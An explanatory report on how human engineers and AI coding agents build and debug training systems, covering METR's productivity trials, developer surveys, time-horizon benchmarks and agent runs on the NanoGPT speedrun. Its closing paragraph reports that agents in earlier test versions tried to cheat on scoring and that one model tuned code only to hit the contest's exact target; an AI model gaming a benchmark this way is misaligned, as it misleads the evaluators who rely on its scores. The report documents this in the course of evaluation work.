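# Human engineers and AI coding agents in building and debugging AI training systems

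## What does the engineering behind a training run consist of?

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The training code feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, whose size is called the loss. A training run is one execution of this process, from launch until the model is finished or abandoned. Large runs use thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) for weeks or months. Arcee AI, a US developer of open models, trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for just over 30 days.

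Training infrastructure is the software and operations behind a training run: loading the data, distributing the work across chips, saving progress, writing the low-level programs that make the chips run fast, and launching and monitoring the run. Until a few years ago, people did all of this with ordinary software tools. Coding agents, which are language models that read and edit code, run commands and act on the results over many steps, now do much of it alongside them. How much time the agents save, and how much a company would lose by going back to people alone, depend heavily on the task.

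### One run from code to finished model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of a family of six models in unusual detail. The largest has 375 billion parameters and processed 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main training phase.

Before a chip can use any text, a data pipeline has to turn it into tokens, mix the sources in fixed proportions, and freeze the result so that the same settings always produce the same batches. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) treats this as a distributed-systems problem in its own right. Changing the tokeniser late means processing trillions of tokens again, which can use up a project's whole allocation of machine time. The pipeline in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language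 Models* (2026) also shuffles the documents and packs them so that each process reads one file straight through instead of jumping between many.

The model code defines the network and the rule for updating it. K2's largest model has 61 layers and sends each token through only about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters. Much of the engineering at this stage consists of small trial runs. The K2 Team had planned to process about 67 million tokens per update, but halved that number after testing scaled-down versions of the plan on tiny models.

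A model this size does not fit on one chip. Its finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, one of K2's Nvidia H200 chips holds 141, and training needs room for a good deal besides the weights. Engineers therefore split the work in several ways at once:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch, then averages the resulting updates.
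- Tensor parallelism cuts the individual matrices inside a layer into pieces and spreads them over several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to successive chips, and the data passes from one to the next.

Large runs commonly combine all of these, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes. The combination often causes bugs because code that works on one chip may go subtly wrong on several.

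GPU kernels do the arithmetic on each chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Most kernels come from software libraries, but teams that want more speed write their own, often fusing several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. This work continues after launch. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers adding fused kernels and retuning the parallel layout while a model was training.

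Even starting the job takes effort at this scale, because tens of thousands of processes loading the same Python libraries at once can overload a shared file system before training begins. Foreman addressed this with a tool that copies the software from machine to machine, which gets Argonne's entire Aurora supercomputer ready in under 13 minutes.

A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which hold everything needed to resume it: the parameters, the internal state of the update rule, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. K2's runs saved one about every 250 updates, or roughly 8 billion tokens for the largest model. Saving can stall training. For a 20-billion-parameter model, Foreman measured a checkpoint of 232 gigabytes and a stall of about 24 seconds if the chips wait for the write to finish. Keeping only the latest checkpoint is risky because, if the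 run has started to go wrong, that checkpoint will contain the damage.

Monitoring and repair fill the remaining weeks. The K2 Team had commands to launch, stop and recover a run, and a monitor that restarted it or rolled it back when the loss became abnormal. Some of this automation works without anyone present. On 23 May 2026 a job on Aurora stopped producing output after its 37th update, with no error message. After 30 minutes a watchdog program killed it, a script guessed which machine to replace, and the job was launching again within seconds. Engineers also restart jobs deliberately. Over ten days at ByteDance, one training job on about 1,000 GPUs was started 28 times, sometimes after a fault and sometimes because engineers wanted to change the code.

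The team then trained K2's largest model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text with longer documents, and post-trained it for about 13 days. During post-training, they trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with an automatic score), merged them, and used worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. Each stage needed its own code and launches, and could fail in different ways.

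### Three kinds of work, and how soon the engineer knows

Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The engineering at issue here belongs mostly to building and running. Within it, writing training code, optimising kernels and diagnosing failed or diverging runs are worth keeping apart, because they differ in how quickly and how clearly an engineer learns whether the work succeeded. (A run diverges when its loss rises or becomes undefined and does not recover.)

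Kernels give the best feedback. An engineer runs the new kernel on sample inputs, compares the output with that of a slower version known to be correct, and times it. This usually takes seconds or minutes and produces a number. The engineer can also compare the kernel's speed with the roofline, the highest speed that the chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow for the operation. But a test on inputs of one length would miss a kernel's faulty handling of variable-length text, which Wan and colleagues list among the causes of memory errors in production.

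An engineer can quickly tell whether training code runs and how fast, but it can take days to find out whether the code trains as good a model as it should. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a case from training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs. For two days the loss fell smoothly and the logs showed nothing wrong, but at around a trillion tokens the model was scoring worse on evaluations than an older model little more than half its size had at the same point. The cause was a silent error, a fault that triggers no warning but makes the trained model worse. The tensor-parallel code had given every chip the same random seed, so the pieces of each matrix started out with correlated values. The team found the fix, a couple of lines of code, within a day of noticing the gap, but had to restart the run from the beginning.

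Engineers can get faster feedback on some changes. Whenever Foreman's team merges new upstream code, it first runs 50 updates under fixed conditions and requires the loss, gradient size and peak memory to match the old version exactly. This test works for changes that should leave the model as it was, but a change meant to improve the model has no earlier result to match, so engineers still need trial runs and evaluations.

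Diagnosis gives engineers the worst feedback, at least when the fault leaves no error message. Wan and colleagues report that faults with a clear error take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. One hang without a useful message took more than an hour and a half of manual work, and a chip that was silently miscalculating took over eight hours of stress testing to find. An undefined loss looks the same whether it comes from bad data, a bug or a defective chip. Repairs are also hard to confirm, because an intermittent fault can disappear for a while on its own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of large runs as relying on heuristics and improvised interventions.

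### What a coding agent does in a session

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, and a session may chain dozens of steps. The agent can run any command a person could type in the same terminal, which on a training cluster can include submitting a job and reading its logs.

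The person sets the task, supplies background that is not in the files, and can interrupt the agent. They also decide what the agent may do without asking. In one mode, it requests approval before every edit and command; in another, a separate classifier screens its actions and blocks the risky ones. The agent's file edits are easy to undo, but its actions on remote systems, which make up most of a large training cluster, may not be.

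Somebody has to check the work an agent returns. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to give the agent checks it can run itself, and says that the more quantitative those checks are, the easier it is for the agent to verify its own work. A kernel's speed can be benchmarked, but an explanation of why the loss went up is much harder to check quantitatively. This is a reason to expect agents to do better at kernel work than at diagnosing a rise in the loss.

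How much of the work the person does varies. Epoch AI rates automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the human directs and reviews everything. At level 4, the agent completes most of a task from a broad request while the human supervises and approves. At level 5, there is little or no human involvement. Beyond individual tasks, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

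### What human-only engineering means

Human-only engineering uses no language models, but can use all conventional software tools and automation. No agent, chatbot or autocomplete built on a language model writes or reviews code, reads logs or suggests the cause of a failure. Engineers still have compilers, test suites, profilers, job schedulers and programs that search for the fastest kernel settings. Runs can also still restart automatically, since neither Aurora's watchdog nor ByteDance's system for evicting suspect machines and rolling back bad code needs a language model.

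The restriction applies to the engineers' work, not the training recipe. K2's recipe, for example, included roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. A company could still use a language model to generate such data, but people would have to write and debug the pipeline.

Switching to an older or different model is usually less disruptive than returning to human-only engineering. A company might lose a model because the model refuses the work, because a law or security measure bars it, or because the service that runs it fails. A security measure has already caused a partial loss. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI examined, computing power given to Astra-class models fell by a further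 59%, and increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover models under training and experiment, so they don't measure engineers switching assistants, but they show how readily work moves to whatever remains available. Engineers would have to work without AI only if every substitute were also barred or broken.

### Faster tasks, more value, earlier finish

A speed-up factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A value gain is how much more useful a person's total output becomes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates the two with a worked example (METR, 2026). In a version adapted to training work, an engineer with a 40-hour week changes training code and diagnoses failed runs, and an agent speeds up the code changes by a factor of four but does not help with diagnosis.

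| | Hours per code change | Hours per diagnosis | Output in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 4 | 4 | 5 changes, 5 diagnoses |
| With the agent | 1 | 4 | 20 changes, 5 diagnoses |

The agent makes code changes 4 times faster. The old week's five code changes and five diagnoses now take 25 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.6. The new week's 20 code changes and five diagnoses would have taken 100 hours without the agent instead of 40, a speed-up of 2.5. The value of a week's work rises by a factor between 1.6 and 2.5, depending on how well extra code changes make up for a shortage of diagnoses. If that value is the square root of changes times diagnoses, it rises from 5 to 10, a factor of 2.

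METR's general result has the same order: the speed-up on old tasks is at most the value gain, which is at most the speed-up on new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this result from a model in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. The model assumes that people know how much AI helps them on each task and divide their time accordingly, which real engineers may not do.

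A project speeds up by less than its engineering does, because faster coding does not shorten the time on the chips, which is part of the critical path (the chain of steps that sets the finishing date). Suppose a model needs ten weeks of the old mix of engineering and then ten weeks on the chips that no engineer can shorten. If the engineering goes 1.6 times as fast, it takes 6.25 weeks and the whole project takes 16.25 weeks instead of 20, so the project finishes only 1.23 times as fast.

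Without the agent, making all 20 code changes would lengthen the engineer's week to 100 hours. A sensible team would drop some of the changes, because some were worth making only when the agent made them quick. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". An estimate of the delay will be too high if it counts the full time a human would need for all of them.

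## Do programmers work faster with AI in trials and surveys?

Programmers probably do work faster with the agents of 2026, but no trial has reliably measured by how much. The most careful experiment found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but it tested tools from early 2025 that are now well out of date. A follow-up with newer tools suggests that AI speeds developers up, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Survey respondents report much larger gains, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

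### The early-2025 trial

Earlier experiments mostly gave programmers artificial tasks or counted their output in lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Both methods can mislead. A model's training data probably includes many versions of a textbook exercise, and a programmer can produce more lines or pull requests without getting more done.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tried to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers of mostly large, well-known open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

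Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, ideally of no more than two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and logged their active working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

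They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. It came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A simple comparison of average times would have given +34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder.

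The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which is 39 percentage points away from the measured result. Economists and machine-learning experts outside the study predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers could roughly rank their tasks by how much AI would help, even though they were wrong about the average. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

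### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is the developers' over-optimism about AI. Nobody had to use it, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

The other four concern how well the tools of the time suited expert developers. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they had often done before. It performed badly in very large codebases. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended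 on it.

These four causes reinforce one another. An expert who already knows what to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to check it. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

The data don't support some simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers broke the no-AI rule in only 3 of 54 recordings. Those who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown. The role of practice is less clear. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor worked faster with AI, but one person is very little evidence. Becker and colleagues call their whole analysis of causes speculative because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately.

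### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks and 143 repositories (project codebases), some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Many developers had by then moved to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The results from METR (2026) appear below beside those of the early-2025 trial, with speed-up factors calculated from the changes in task time.

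| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither of the newer results rules out zero effect. METR still thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new figures are probably a lower bound. Its main reason is that the developers and tasks AI would help most were often missing from the trial.

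Even if a trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, it can understate the time AI saves when developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. An agent cuts four of them to one hour and makes no difference to the other six, so all ten take 28 hours with AI instead of 40, a saving of 30%. But the developer doesn't want to do the tasks the agent speeds up by hand, and keeps three of them out of the trial. The remaining seven take 28 hours without AI and 25 with it, a saving of 11%.

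Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had chosen not to submit some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Refusals skew the sample of developers in the same way. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and those who refuse probably expect the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

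Other developers entered tasks but left some unfinished when the coin flip required them to work without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers tended to abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it is.

Parallel work makes the time logs unreliable. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes explaining it, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends ten minutes checking the result. The task has taken 20 minutes of the developer's time, but a developer who logs the full hour will report no saving. Some developers may correctly log only the 20 minutes, but parallel work probably still biases the estimated saving downwards.

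Developers kept back the tasks on which they believed AI would help most. Leaving out these tasks lowers the estimate, as METR argues, as long as developers are right about which tasks AI helps with more than others, even if they misjudge how much it helps. In the early-2025 trial, they judged the differences between tasks reasonably well, although they were wrong about how much AI helped.

The follow-up data show the same pattern. In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated an average time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, which makes the contrast look somewhat stronger. Savings also varied by developer, with the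 largest estimated at 25%.

TFD then applies a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that these resemble the ones in the trial that gained most from AI. This raises the estimated time saving to about 20%, a speed-up factor of 1.25. TFD does not offer this as a best guess, and it could be too high or too low. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so half may be too many. On the other hand, a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far more than this correction can add.

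### Experiments inside companies

Other studies are hard to compare with METR's because they measure different things. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or something close to it. A single study typically uses about five of them.

The largest published set of randomised experiments predates coding agents. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to a code-completion tool, which ran models weaker than GPT-4, completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

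The best company evidence on agents comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared engineers who used either tool in one week of January with engineers who never used either. It used the non-users' output to estimate how many pull requests the users would have merged without the agents. Over the next four months, the users merged about 24% more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade.

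Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this was not a randomised trial. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and the method correctly showed no effect. But that test could not detect a change in the users' work that happened to begin in January. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools through GitHub.

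Microsoft's engineers had an AI assistant in their code editors before they got agents, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools. A company that went back to human-only engineering would also lose the benefit of those older tools.

Pull request counts are also a poor measure of what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, and the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still have to do.

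A much larger randomised trial could settle some of this. In August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to work without AI, with GitHub Copilot restricted to Claude Haiku, or with Copilot and a choice of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Participants add features to an internal application whose code has never been online, and hidden tests score their work. The registration, last updated on 10 August, gives no results. The researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve at its first attempt, so the trial will leave out some of the work on which AI saves the most time.

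### What programmers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed of their work and its value. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2. AI companies run similar surveys of their own staff, mostly with fewer people.

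Part of the gap may come from "Cadillac tasks", which are worth doing only because an agent makes them quick. In one METR example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work. The week's output would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI, but the website may hardly matter to the academic's research.

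Engineers seem to commonly use agents for work outside their usual tasks or work they would otherwise have put off. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers use agents, respondents described much of their use this way. Of the things they listed as done in the past month only because the agent existed, 23% were prototypes and experiments and 20% were internal tools.

In one of its survey questions about value, METR comes close to asking how many people it would take to replace the agents. It asks respondents how many people with the same skills and knowledge as them, but without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. An answer of 2 would mean that a team of ten would need twenty people without AI to produce work of the same value.

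METR expected respondents to give higher answers to this question than to one about how many months the same value would have taken to deliver without AI, because splitting one person's work among several people takes extra coordination. The answers were not clearly higher. Respondents may have ignored this extra coordination, or may not have thought hard about how the two questions differ. Either way, the answers are a weak basis for planning a team.

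METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep them for one month. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employees are also poorly placed to price the tools, because their employer gets most of the benefit of their faster work.

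There are more general reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have learned from the early-2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected; METR weakly favours the first explanation. METR also examined seven respondents who had put their value gain at 10 or more on at least two questions. Two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

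The survey respondents also seem too optimistic about the past. The median respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3 for March 2025, which was in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

The trial gives a crude idea of how much to discount such answers. Its developers believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated their gains by the same factor, their speed-up of 3 would become 2, and their value gains of 1.4 to 2 would become roughly 0.9 to 1.3. There is no good reason to expect that the error stayed the same as the tools improved, but even a much smaller one would matter for the value figures.

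Records of agents' work avoid some, but not all, of these problems. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff had saved in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, and running several agents at once may explain some of the higher figures. The estimates cover only tasks that people gave to the agent. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, which it believes is substantially lower.

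### From open-source projects to training code

In METR's early-2025 trial, 40 of the 246 tasks came from four machine-learning projects: 17 from flair, a language-processing library; 11 from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library; 10 from gpt-neox, a framework for training large language models; and 2 from transformers, Hugging Face's library of models. Only gpt-neox is training infrastructure in the full sense. One developer did all ten of its tasks, five with AI allowed and five without, which is too few to estimate AI's effect on gpt-neox work separately.

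Whether the trial's results apply to training code depends on the kind of code. An AI company's core training system resembles the projects in METR's trial because it is large and its maintainers know a lot about it that nobody has written down. A script for a single experiment is more like the small, new projects that Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up substantially, even with the tools of early 2025. An engineer changing an unfamiliar part of the system should also gain more from AI than the person who wrote it.

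Finding out whether a change was right can also take longer with training code. METR's trial measured time only until reviewers accepted the change, and a silent error such as the random-seed bug in SmolLM3 could easily go unnoticed in review. Such a trial will overstate the time agents save on training code if they introduce more silent errors than people do, and understate it if they catch more. Neither of METR's trials was designed to test which of these happens.

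This evidence covers almost no diagnosis of failed training runs. A limit of about two hours per task excludes most long investigations, and ordinary bug reports do not involve thousands of chips or intermittent faults. Trials that log only active working time exclude the wait for a training job to show whether a fix has worked.

The early-2025 developers also had years of practice working unaided on their own code. Engineers who have relied on agents for a year or more may be slower if they return to working without them, and Becker and colleagues raised the possibility that unaided coding skills fade. A randomised trial that Anthropic ran with 52 mostly junior engineers gives some evidence on how people learn new code. According to a summary by Clawdbytes (2026), those who used AI to work with an unfamiliar library finished no faster than the others and scored 17% lower on a test of how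 well they understood the code.

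## How well do AI agents write and improve training code on their own?

METR's trials compared people working with and without AI, while benchmarks give the whole task to an agent. On coding and optimisation tasks with a clear score, the best models of late 2026 usually match or beat skilled engineers. They do worse when they have to choose an approach or judge results that no program can score.

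### Scoring agents against people

Researchers compare an agent with an engineer by giving both the same starting code, chips and goal. The goal has to be measurable as a number, such as the time a model takes to train to a given loss. Researchers also cap the time or money each can spend, because code usually gets better with more work.

RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning research engineering tasks, set the pattern for this method. In a July note on measuring agents by cost, METR (2026) says agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The winner therefore depended on when the test stopped. If people catch up with agents after 20 hours, an 8-hour test will show only the agents' lead. METR says most benchmarks of this kind have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours.

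Newer models have surpassed those results. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

### Time horizons of up to 27 hours

METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model on every task, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve to the results:

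P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person takes, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The horizon for a higher success rate is much shorter. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from its 80% figures, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately.

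Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed people on RE-Bench and other tasks, and estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The tasks then began to become too easy for the models. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer, according to METR's release note. Because the best models failed so few tasks, the estimates depended more and more on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

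The November update added longer and harder tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold every year.

An outside check supports the trend more than the exact horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts, or from a guess if nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

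The trend is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For instance, if METR's strongest engineers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

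Multiplying a task's length by the same amount may not always make it harder by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the finding matters more for the early part of METR's trend than for the latest models.

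A long time horizon does not necessarily mean a large speed-up. Suppose a task takes an engineer 27 hours by hand and an agent succeeds at it half the time. The engineer spends three hours writing the request and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. The average time is then 3 + (0.5 × 27) = 16.5 hours, a speed-up of only about 1.6 times. METR says that converting time horizons into actual speed-ups would need detailed records, such as screen recordings, of how people spend their time when they work with AI.

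Some of METR's new tasks have no automatic score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such tasks too, but from a lower level.

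The usual explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. A program can check a GPU kernel, but choosing a training recipe for a large run is more like designing an evaluation, because people can't quickly tell whether the choice was good.

### Cheap gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of what agents can add to training code that people have already worked hard to improve. It is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, as fast as possible. Contributors use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not trained on. They can change the network, the update rule, the settings and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Muon, an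 update rule invented for the contest, is now widely used outside it.

METR used the contest to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money, which first required estimating the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken them 142 hours in all. Those records added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind the other records from their code and discussions. Its estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low for the six records covered in the interviews. Scaling them up to match the interviews gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

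METR's figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the published research that contributors drew on and their general thinking and discussion. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours on thinking and discussion over the year, which is a lot compared with the 1,650 hours METR estimates for everyone's work on all 82 records.

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents. Each run lasted up to five days and could cost up to $10,000, including the model and the chips used for experiments. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds.

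METR plots improvement against spending and draws human progress as a straight line, because each further 1% improvement has cost people about the same since early 2025. An agent's curve climbs quickly and then flattens. METR calls the budget at which the two lines cross the "expenditure horizon". The agent achieves more than people for the same money only below this budget.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At that point, the agent and a person would each have made training about 1.3% faster. The agent's final code made training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 spent on people would have made it about 4% faster.

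METR repeated the calculation for the two best models and found that the crossing point depends heavily on the assumed price of human work.

| | Gain after re-testing | Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero. They seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their code again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

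At 16 hours for each 1% gain, an experienced contributor would have needed about 24 hours to match Opus 4.8 and 16 to match GPT-5.5. An agent with 32 H100 chips and up to five days did the equivalent of two or three days of that person's work.

Running the agent again would not necessarily bring another 1.5%. METR compares this to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low ones, few will be left for a second run. People can reach higher, so they keep making progress at about the same price.

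Even so, a company would save money by using the agent for the easy improvements. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then makes almost no further progress. If people would have charged $2,500 for the same improvement, the company saves $2,000 by starting with the agent and then switching to people. If it went back to using only human engineers, it would lose that saving but keep the later improvements, which only people were finding anyway.

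The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, and those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer especially liked a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 wrote after measuring how long each training step took. But the agents' changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs", and were less likely than human ones to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the code, largely by adjusting the same few settings.

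Some changes worked only for the contest's exact target. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the goal. In earlier versions of the test, agents tried to cheat outright, so METR moved the timer and the scoring code to files the agents could not edit.

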